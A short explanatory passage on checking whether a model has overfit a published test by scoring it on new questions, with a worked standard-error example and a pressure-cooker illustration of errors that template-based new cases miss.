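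The best check is to write new cases and compare scores. Suppose a model gets 98% of 200 published questions right and 80% of 200 new ones of the same difficulty. The standard error of the difference is about three percentage points, so an 18-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. But new cases made from the old templates would miss errors that remain outside those templates. A kitchen model trained on a published altitude test might answer correctly for every altitude and still say that water boils at 100 °C in a pressure cooker. The new cases should therefore change the pressure in a way that the published test did not.
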